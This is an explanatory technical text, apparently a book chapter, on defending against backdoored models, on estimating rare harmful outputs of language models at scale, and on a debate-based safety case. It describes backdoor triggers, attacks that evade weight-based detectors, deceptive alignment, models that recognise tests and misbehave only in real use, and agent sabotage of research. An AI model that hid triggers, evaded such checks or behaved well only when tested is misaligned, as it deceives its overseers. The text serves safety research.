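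Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to protect the bank without finding the backdoor. The company could prove that it ran an agreed training program with honestly drawn random numbers, but this is much harder to arrange if the bank is also paying for the company's expertise. The bank could train the model a little further on its own data, but some backdoors survive that. The bank could also add noise to each application, as in randomized smoothing, if it knows roughly how much the trigger changes an application.

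### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender doesn't have to search the model for a trigger, but sees one input at the moment of use and has to judge whether that input is the trigger. Let F be a class of functions that answer 0 or 1. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D and an honest function f from F.
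2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from F that disagrees with f on x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender gets f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender can read the whole function and draw more inputs from D, and must then accept or reject.

The class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing is already right with probability 1/2. The guarantee holds for every D, every f and every permitted f*, but a random draw of x* replaces "for every x*", as in the games against nature.

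A class of 10,000 locks shows why that matters. Each lock opens for exactly one four-digit code, and D makes all codes equally likely. The attacker chooses an honest lock, and then a random draw picks the trigger, say 4071. Unless 4071 already opens the honest lock, the attacker has to switch to the lock that 4071 opens. The two locks disagree on two of the 10,000 codes, so the switch is allowed if ε is at least 0.0002.

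The defender rejects whenever the code opens the lock. With an honest lock and a random code, the defender raises a false alarm one time in 10,000. With the switched lock, the defender misses the trigger only if the trigger is also the honest lock's code, which again has a probability of one in 10,000.

If the attacker picks the trigger, no defense can do noticeably better than guessing. The attacker takes a random lock, uses the code that opens it as the trigger, and replaces the lock with another random one. The defender then sees a random lock and an unrelated code that doesn't open it. An honest lock with a random code nearly always looks the same. The attacker has removed a special case instead of adding one, and the defender can't tell which function was the original. The same attack works if the trigger is random but the attacker sees it before choosing f, so the order of the steps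 matters too.

The random trigger is more realistic for some attackers than for others. If an ordinary applicant bribes the company before it delivers the model, the application is close to a random draw. But a company free to use any input can look for one where the change is hardest to notice.

### Predicting the honest answer

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of F, the measure of variety that determined the sample sizes for controller designs. Christiano and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is d, the defender can reach a confidence of at least 1 − 15dε. No defender can exceed the larger of 1/2 and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2.

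The upper limit comes from a class with no regularity that the defender can use. F has VC dimension d, so its functions produce every possible pattern of answers on some set of d inputs. The attacker gives d − 1 of these inputs probability ε each and the last one the remaining probability. The honest pattern on the d − 1 inputs is random, and the attacker flips the answer on the trigger. The new pattern is just as likely as the old one, so the defender can only guess on these inputs.

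To reach 1 − 15dε, the defender predicts what the honest function would answer on the given input, and rejects if the function it received answers differently. An algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth makes this prediction from m − 1 labelled examples and errs with probability at most d/m. But the defender may have received f*, in which case the examples are labelled by f* and a few of the labels may be wrong.

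The defender therefore uses small batches. If the batch size m is about 1/(5ε), a batch contains an altered label with probability at most 1/5. The defender makes a prediction from each of many independent batches and takes the majority. Altered labels very rarely affect as many as a quarter of the predictions. The majority can still be wrong if another quarter would have been wrong even with correct labels. This has probability at most 4d/m, because the trigger is a random draw from D and the algorithm is accurate on random draws. For an honest function, the corresponding bound is 2d/m. The average of the two bounds is 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

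With a VC dimension d of 10 and ε at one in a million, each batch has 200,000 examples and the confidence is about 99.985%. If d is a billion, which is plausible for a large neural network, the guarantee is better than guessing only when ε is below one in 30 billion. A secret phrase could well be that rare in ordinary use. The bigger problem is that the prediction algorithm takes exponential time.

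### Defenders with limited time

An efficient learning algorithm can replace the slow one if it runs in polynomial time and can learn every function in F to any accuracy from random examples. The defender then trains a new function on each batch and combines their outputs by vote. Christiano and colleagues use just over 200·ln(1/δ) votes, so 99% confidence requires 922 functions. The attacker's ε must also be below one over some polynomial in the input length and 1/δ.

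Learning is sufficient for defence but not necessary. Suppose a class contains one completely random function for each n-bit key. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions from examples, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no f* close to f, and the defender can accept everything.

Efficient defence is impossible for general programs if two cryptographic assumptions hold. Christiano and colleagues consider all polynomial-size circuits, which can compute anything that a reasonably short program computes in reasonable time. They assume that one-way functions exist, and that there is an efficient obfuscator, which rewrites programs so that nobody with limited computing time can distinguish the rewritten versions of two equivalent programs. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when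 f* differs from f on a single input and the defender is given that input. The honest function's answers look random to anyone without its secret key, so a changed answer doesn't stand out, and the obfuscation hides the special case in the program.

Unlimited computing time would solve this. If the inputs have 100 bits and a million bits are enough to describe each circuit, the VC dimension is at most a million, and the slow method fails with probability below 10^(−22). The defender has all the information needed to recognise the trigger but can't extract that information in time.

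Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branches on its value, and ends at a leaf marked 0 or 1. Suppose D makes all inputs equally likely and each tree has at most s leaves. The defender follows the given input to its leaf and rejects if the leaf is so deep that a random input would reach it with probability at most δ/s.

An honest tree rarely causes a false alarm, because it has at most s leaves, so a random input lands on one of these unlikely leaves with probability at most s × δ/s = δ. For the altered tree, let k and k* be the depths at which x* ends in f and f*. At most k + k* bits determine both paths, so a random input follows both with probability at least 2^(−(k+k*)). All those inputs get different answers from f and f*, so this probability can't exceed ε. If ε is below (δ/s)², at least one of the two leaves must have probability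 below δ/s. Because x* was random, its leaf in f is rarely that unlikely, so the unlikely leaf is nearly always the one in f*.

For trees with 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.01, the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more, while a balanced tree of that size is about 10 deep. The guarantee holds only if ε is below one in 10 billion. The check takes no longer than using the tree once and needs no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic because it looks at how the function computed its answer. They would like one for other classes of functions, but give an example with simple logical formulas in which checking each gate separately doesn't detect the difference. The original and altered formulas disagree on a single input, yet no gate in the altered one ever receives an unusual combination of values.

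### Removing a trigger without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) remove backdoors without looking for them. The attacker may choose the input x*, but not the distribution D or the correct answers. The defender only needs to run the model, and never relies on its answer to x*.

The defender uses the same self-correction that earlier repaired a program that is right on most inputs. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of one number between 0 and 10, and someone asks for its value at 4. The defender instead queries the model at two random points, 7 and 9, and gets 23 and 29. The line through (7, 23) and (9, 29) gives 14 at 4. As before, rare wrong answers seldom spoil the result, and the defender takes the median over several pairs.

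When each input has n numbers, the defender needs two points on a straight line with x*, each of which must look like an ordinary random input on its own. Drawing one at random and the other evenly along the line doesn't work. In a 100-dimensional ball centred on x*, half of the evenly drawn points would lie within half a radius of x*, a region that holds only 2^(−100) of the ball's volume. A supplier could corrupt that whole region without reducing the model's measured accuracy. The correct method draws points mostly near the surface, so the two points are usually close together and far from x*. Extending the line back to x* then magnifies small errors in the model's answers.

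The error can grow by a factor of 20n. With n = 100, a model accurate to within 0.001 on nearly all inputs yields an answer at x* that is accurate to within 2. In return, the guarantee holds for every x*, because the defender makes the random draws. Each D has a fixed reference function, and the answer lies within the stated error of that function whichever accurate model the supplier delivered. The supplier can still steer the answer within that margin.

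The bank's random sample is useful again here. It can't reveal a backdoor, but it can show that the model is accurate on average, and the defence requires nothing else of the model. The other requirement is that the correct answers belong to a suitable class:

| Correct answers are close to | Defender's own labelled examples | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n numbers | None | Grows up to 20n times |
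| A linear function plus honest random noise | Some | Grows on the order of n^0.9 times |
| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | None | Grows on the order of (nd²)^d times |
| A sum of parities with large weights | Some | Up to slightly more than 4 times for yes-or-no answers |

For polynomials, the defender queries d + 1 points on a line and fits a curve. With n = 100 and d = 3, (nd²)^d is 729 million, so the model would have to be extremely precise. Goldwasser and colleagues show that such rapid growth is unavoidable if the defender has to recover the true value. On a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the polynomial (1 − |x|²)² equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.0001 on all but a fraction of at most e^(−50) of the ball. A model that always answers 0 is therefore accurate almost everywhere, and the defender can't tell from its answers whether the right value at the centre is 0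 or 1.

The last row of the table covers functions of yes-or-no inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are the checksums from the self-correction example. If every nonzero weight has size at least τ, an accurate model must give noticeable weight to the same parities as the true function. The defender queries the model to find these parities, then estimates their weights from its own labelled examples. The defender takes only the list of parities from the model, and every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list. This produces a complete clean model instead of one answer at a time.

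The class includes shallow decision trees. For trees of depth 5, τ is 1/16 and the delivered model may be wrong on at most one input in about 37,000. The clean model is then wrong on at most slightly more than one input in 9,200.

### Why language models fall outside

All of these results assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a known set and that the right answers follow a simple mathematical rule. Prompts don't have a known uniform distribution, and for tasks like the contract summaries mentioned earlier, no formula gives the right answer to one prompt from the answers to random others.

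Asking a language model several rewordings of a prompt and taking the majority answer looks similar, but the rewordings all stay close to the original. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same objection to using randomized smoothing against backdoors, since a supplier can corrupt everything near x*. Nearby inputs can be corrupted even without special effort. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored language models also misbehaved on trigger words that nobody had used to plant the backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

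The defence must assume something about the data. A defence that worked for every distribution could not, in general, need much less data than training a new model, because a learner with enough labelled examples could treat them as the whole distribution and use them to answer the defence's queries, without any delivered model. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) automates the search for functions that allow self-correction, with help from a language model. Its benchmark has 80 functions, such as logarithms and the activation functions inside neural networks. This work may help protect numerical components, but it is far from covering written answers.

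### Finding triggers in trained networks

The impossibility results assume an attacker who can write the model's weights directly. Many practical attacks instead fine-tune an existing model, training it further on examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour, and this can leave traces.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each of roughly 50,000 word pieces. Ordinary fine-tuning also favours some word pieces, so the method compares each score with those from clean fine-tunes of the same original model, and five of these are enough. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models, the top-ranked word piece was part of the trigger. If those 14 were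 a random sample, the method could still miss up to 19% of ordinary backdoors on such models, at 95% confidence.

The method fails against attackers who plan for it. Khilar trained backdoors to evade the method, and two kinds of evasion succeeded every time, one of them without weakening the backdoor. Finding the trigger also doesn't remove the backdoor. After Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

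Khilar argues that the results are consistent with the impossibility theorems, citing another researcher, Kaneko, who claims that a defender can reconstruct from the weights any backdoor that training on poisoned examples can install. If that holds for large networks, a supplier who edits weights directly poses a greater risk to an approver than one who only fine-tunes. But the experiments didn't test models much larger than a billion weights.

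A more widely tested scanner from Microsoft runs the suspect model and tries to make it repeat the poisoned examples it memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output, in models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 21% at 95% confidence. The scanner has no formal guarantee, and it depends on the model repeating what it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it.

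These methods also depend on what the defender has and knows. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), like Khilar, assumes that the defender has the weights from before and after fine-tuning and that the original model was clean. The bank has no clean original if the same company trained the model from scratch. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights, assumes instead that the defender knows what harm the attacker wants to cause.

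Some experimental evidence supports detection at run time, as in the game. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted triggers that make models with 1 and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German, and found internal features that separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The researchers knew the triggers and used them to find those features. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple detectors that did nearly as well on other backdoored models, even when the detectors' training examples gave no hint of the trigger.

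But the game presents the trigger half the time, whereas in real use the trigger is rare. If one prompt in a million contains it, a detector that flags 1% of ordinary prompts raises about 10,000 false alarms for each prompt with the trigger. A bank could have a person review flagged loan applications, but this would be hard to do for a chatbot with millions of users.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors mainly as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when it doesn't. No attacker picks a trigger at random in that case, so their positive theorems don't carry over directly. They are wary of defences that retrain the model, because a similar training process would have caused the problem. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might identify the part of the model that recognises training.

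A defender may also have the full training record, which the game doesn't provide. In the circuit example, anyone with the secret key used to build the altered function could easily detect the trigger. An approver who can demand a model's training data and earlier versions should, since no number of clean test results can replace them.

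## Rare failures of language models at deployment scale

Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 2,995 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use, and every answer is harmless. By the zero-failure bound, the company can be 95% confident that at most one answer in a thousand is harmful. If users then send a billion prompts, a failure rate at that limit would produce about a million harmful answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands.

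The million is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in a billion answers would take about 3 billion tests with no failures. Even then, a model that fails at exactly that rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a billion answers.

### Two kinds of chance

Both the prompt a chatbot receives and the answer it gives depend on chance. The model picks each word of its answer at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far. Let p(x) be the probability that the answer to prompt x is harmful. The overall failure rate is the average of p(x) over the prompts in D.

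Two chatbots can have the same average failure rate but very different risks. Suppose the first always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and never to the others, while the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt. A test that samples one answer per prompt can't distinguish them. Anyone who sends the second chatbot the same prompt 2,995 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the first chatbot answers a prompt safely once, repeating that prompt will never produce a harmful answer. A company must sample many answers to the same prompt to find out which kind of chatbot it has.

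### Bounding the risk of one prompt

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, fix a single prompt and bound the probability of a harmful answer to it. They start with a standard method from 1934, the Clopper–Pearson interval. The tester samples n answers and counts the harmful ones, k. At 95% confidence, the interval's ends are the solutions of two equations:

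- At the upper end, k or fewer harmful answers would occur with probability 2.5%.
- At the lower end, k or more harmful answers would occur with probability 2.5%.

For example, four harmful answers in 1,000 give an interval from 0.11% to 1.02%. If k = 0, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 2,995 clean answers, the upper end is 0.123%, slightly more than the 0.1% from the zero-failure bound, because the interval splits its 5% chance of error between the two ends.

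For a well-trained model, the lower end is nearly always 0. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 4 times in 10 million, a tester must sample about 2.5 million answers on average to see one. Nazeri and colleagues therefore search for harmful answers instead of sampling until one appears.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The search follows promising branches and gives each partial answer to a safety oracle, such as a classifier or a human moderator. Nazeri and colleagues assume that nothing written later can make a harmful beginning harmless, so the search can stop at a harmful branch and count its whole probability. The total probability of the harmful branches it finds can't exceed p(x), because any harmful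 branches it missed can only add to the total.

To choose branches, the search compares the model's internal state with the average states for 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. If this guide is poor, the search finds less and the lower bound is smaller, but the bound still holds with certainty. These are results for four prompts, at the same sampling settings:

| Prompt asks for | Model | Upper limit from sampling | Lower limit from the search |
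|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for authorised use | Phi-4 | 26% | 2 × 10^(−14) |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 5.2% | 4 × 10^(−7) |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 9.2% | 8 × 10^(−10) |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.2% | 2 × 10^(−8) |

The sampling limits are so high because each method could generate only 1,000 tokens. Judging by those limits, that was enough for between 12 and 69 complete answers. A larger budget would lower the limits, but the search can't, because it can prove only that harmful answers exist, not that they are rare. It shows that if users sent the bomb prompt a billion times, the model would give at least 400 harmful answers on average.

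The bound also depends on which outputs the oracle classifies as harmful. For the first three prompts, the oracle was a short list of banned words. An answer to the Wi-Fi prompt counted as harmful if it mentioned Scapy, a Python package with many legitimate uses in network testing.

The failure rate also depends on temperature, a sampling setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. In the bomb example, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the lower bound from 4 × 10^(−7) to 4 × 10^(−19). If a company tests a model at one temperature and deploys it at another, its tests sample from a different distribution of answers than the deployed model produces.

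### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A company can't study every prompt that users will send, but it can measure p(x) for a sample of prompts and extrapolate to the worst prompt in a much larger set. Jones and colleagues do this, and they call p(x) the prompt's elicitation probability.

If 1,000 prompts all produce harmless answers, an ordinary test records 1,000 identical passes. But the prompts' elicitation probabilities, their chances of producing a harmful answer, can range from one in a trillion to one in ten. The largest ones show how close the model came to failing. If the harmful answer is one particular sentence, the tester can compute its probability, however small, directly in a single run of the model.

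Jones and colleagues convert each p(x) into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)),

which rises with p(x). Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, shows that the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the type named after Gumbel, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. For high scores, ln S(ψ) is then close to a straight line:

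ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they look for the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) = 1/n gives

ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a,

and converting back gives a probability of exp(−e^(−ψ_n)).

The formula has a simple consequence. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 10^(−6) and the top 0.1% above 10^(−4). The exponent fell from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, so the forecast keeps dividing it by 1.5:

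| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

The first prompt that works half the time should appear after about 2.4 billion prompts. This forecast is sensitive to the fit. If the true factor is 1.4 instead of 1.5, such a prompt appears only after about 49 billion.

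### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts as a test set to forecast the results for much larger sets. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models.

They made three forecasts: the elicitation probability of the worst prompt, the share of prompts above some threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if every prompt gets one answer. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors:

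| Forecast | Typical error, Gumbel tail | Typical error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 times | 330 times |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. A tenfold error is large, though the quantities being forecast range over many orders of magnitude. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were too low in 34% of cases, against 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

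These experiments mostly counted one exact sentence as harmful, although a model could give the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Forecasts for the worst prompt were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. When no test prompt worked half the time but a later one did, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases. These forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts.

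Jones and colleagues also tried the method on a different kind of failure. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and asked multiple-choice questions with one bad answer, such as one showing a desire for power. On questions where no test prompt made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, slightly better than the baseline's 18.

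The experiments checked forecasts at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, though Jones and colleagues think forecasts for billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. In one of their applications, the forecasts overestimated more the further they extrapolated. A straight line through ten points also can't reveal a separate group of prompts that work for a different reason, such as prompts with a secret trigger.

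### Estimating a probability without seeing a failure

The tail method needs elicitation probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most likely token, so each prompt's elicitation probability is either 0 or 1. If no test prompt produces a failure, every measured probability is 0 and there is no tail to fit.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compare methods for estimating these probabilities in small models with one, two and four layers. They draw prompts from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and estimate how often the model's next token will be a particular target. The targets have true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method may run the model about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most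 targets even once. To get reference values, they run each model on 4.3 billion prompts.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution, Q, where the target is more common, and corrects for this by weighting each prompt by D(x)/Q(x). Suppose one prompt in a million contains a certain word, and the model fails on 40% of those and on no others. If half the prompts under Q contain the word, 1,000 draws should produce about 200 failures. Each has a weight of 2 × 10^(−6), so the estimate is 200 × 2 × 10^(−6)/1,000, or 4 × 10^(−7), which is the true failure rate. But a tester who doesn't know about the word has to search for it, and if the search never finds a failing prompt, the estimate is 0.

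Importance sampling can also be used on the answers to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal state to make harmful answers more common, samples 1,000 answers per prompt and reweights them to correct for the alteration. The estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling.

Wu and Hilton's other two methods, called activation extrapolation, don't need a failing prompt. They model the network's activations, which are the numbers inside it, and estimate how often these would reach values that produce the target. The better method splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

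For example, suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually large, each of which happens once in 10,000 prompts. The sample should contain six or seven prompts with a large first part and as many with a large second part. If the parts are independent, it probably contains none with both, but combining every first part with every second part gives about 43 artificial failures in 4.3 billion combinations, which correctly estimates the probability as 10^(−8). If the parts always become large together, the estimate is the same, but the true probability is 10^(−4), 10,000 times higher.

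Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The average losses were:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the target's score | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
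| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens chosen separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, tokens chosen jointly | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size. Its best loss for four layers was 1.48, equivalent to an estimate about 11 times too high or 4 times too low. Recombining activations improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse loss than importance sampling, which suggests that the parts of the activations are not independent.

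### The case for not searching

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, remains interested in the methods that did worse, and its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why. Developers usually reduce rare failures by searching for prompts that cause them and training the model on those prompts. This stops working when failures become too rare to find, but a billion users may still run into them.

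An analyst might still be able to estimate the risk from the model's structure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 10^(−40). Nobody could find an example by sampling, but the calculation takes only 20 measurements, one for each feature. Wu and Hilton give a cleaner example, in which a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives 2^(−256) as a reasonable estimate of the probability.

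Assuming independence can also give badly wrong estimates. The Center describes a network whose first layer computes an unpredictable yes-or-no value from the input. The second layer computes the same value again and checks that the two agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time and treats the two values as independent coin tosses would estimate a 50% chance of agreement. The Center considers this a fundamental flaw of its layer-by-layer approach and hopes to model all layers together.

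The Center also concedes that accurate estimates are infeasible for arbitrary functions, because the problem is at least NP-hard. It hopes that estimates for trained models can be good enough if they use the information that training put into the models. This is still a research programme, and the Center acknowledges that its methods had not beaten importance sampling.

### Scoring the estimates

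*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that the ranking of these methods depends on how they are scored. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of 0, which importance sampling often gives for the rarest targets. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. An approver with a real model doesn't know those probabilities, so the adjusted scores are better than the approver could expect.

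Parulekar and Liu use a loss that stays finite at 0 and lets the tester choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also break a rare event into easier steps. Their method starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, varies them at random and repeats. If one in ten survives each of nine rounds, the estimate is 10^(−9).

When underestimates and overestimates are about equally bad, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates are much worse, recombined activations did better than the new method, because their estimates tend to be too high. Someone deciding whether to release a model would usually prefer an overestimate to an underestimate, at least for catastrophic failures.

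The reference values are also uncertain. A target with probability one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu found this error small compared with most methods' errors, though it matters for the rarest targets.

The method can also count activations that no actual text would produce, and the paper describes its results as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds. All these experiments used networks with at most four layers and failures of a single token, so they are not yet a reliable basis for judging a chatbot that writes long answers.

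### When the prompts change

Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate applies only to D, the distribution the prompts were sampled from. Let U be the distribution of prompts in use. If no prompt is more than M times as likely under U as under D, then a failure rate of at most ε under D implies a failure rate of at most Mε under U, by the earlier bound for a mild mismatch.

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most ε = 10^(−4) takes 29,956 tests without a failure. If M = 100, perhaps because the company starts selling its chatbot to hospitals and some medical questions become 100 times as common, the failure rate in use is at most 1%. That allows up to 10 million failures in a billion answers. The rate can rise 100-fold if all the failures involve those medical questions. Keeping the rate in use to at most 10^(−4) would require ε = 10^(−6), or about 3 million tests without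 a failure.

Once M reaches 10,000, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. The company can't learn M just by comparing samples of old and new prompts, because a prompt too rare to appear in either sample could be a million times as likely under U.

A user who looks for one failing prompt, x*, can make M much larger. If this user sends x* every time, its probability under U is 1, so M is at least 1/D(x*). Suppose x* has 20 tokens, each with a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in its place under D. Then D(x*) is 10^(−60), and M is at least 10^60. Longer prompts can be even rarer, so M has no upper limit.

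The company can still bound the total number of failures if such users are few. If they send a share λ of all prompts and the rest satisfy the earlier bound, the overall failure rate is at most Mε + λ. With λ = 0.1% and Mε = 1%, that is 1.1%. This bound is useful for harms that add up, such as bad advice on minor matters, but much less useful if a single harmful answer could help someone build a weapon.

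The input x* doesn't have to produce the harmful answer every time. If it does so with probability 1%, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of getting that answer at least once. Jones and colleagues say their forecasts don't cover users who adapt their prompts to the model.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently in use than in testing because it detects that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that signs of such detection in a model's reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A model might also detect a test without writing anything about it.

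If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the tests it recognises provide no evidence about its behaviour in use. If it recognises 20.6% of 2,995 tests, about 2,378 informative ones remain, and the 95% upper limit on its failure rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.13%. If it recognises 99.9%, three informative tests remain and the limit is 63%. These limits assume that the unrecognised tests resemble ordinary use. If the model mainly recognises tests of its most dangerous behaviour, recognising even 20.6% of the tests could hide all of that behaviour.

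When a model can tell tests from real use, M in the bound is large, because prompts that look real to the model are rare under D and common under U. A model that mistakes one test prompt in a million for real use, and misbehaves on 1% of the prompts it takes for real, has a failure rate of 10^(−8) in tests and close to 1% in use. It has a 99.997% probability of passing all 2,995 tests.

The Alignment Research Center thinks that estimating a failure rate as low as 10^(−8) could help catch a deceptive model. It argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a harmless model to take by accident. A deceptive model should have a much higher failure rate, even in tests, because it occasionally mistakes a test for real use. The estimate could therefore be off by a large factor and still distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one.

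But a deceptive model could behave well until it sees a prompt the testers can't write. For example, it might misbehave only when someone shows it the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. If the testers' distribution gives that prompt zero probability, even an exact estimate of the failure rate under D won't count this failure. The Center hopes to include everything the model knows about its future prompts in the estimate, but doesn't yet have a way to do so.

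## A safety case that tolerates a bounded error rate

A developer who can't rule out rare failures can try to show that those failures won't cause serious harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) takes this approach for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues wrote it for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence it needs doesn't exist yet.

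In the sketch, developers send the agent a research question, and it works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main danger is sabotage. The agent might fake data or plant bugs that lead the developers to false conclusions.

Buhl and colleagues don't claim that every action is right. Their claim is closer to this:

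*At most a share ε of the agent's actions are wrong, and for every choice of which ones are wrong, the result is tolerable.*

The "for every" now covers the possible placements of the errors instead of the actions. The argument has four parts:

1. Training has taught the agent to play a debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays the game this well is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases.
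3. During use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

### Training by debate

A random sample can't establish ε here, because people may be unable to tell whether a sampled action is right. Buhl and colleagues assume the agent is slightly better at research than humans, so they have a second AI system look for flaws. They train both systems on the verdicts of a judge, a model that imitates human judgment.

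*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One debater writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the coder traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, and the coder cites the documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A judge can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the code.

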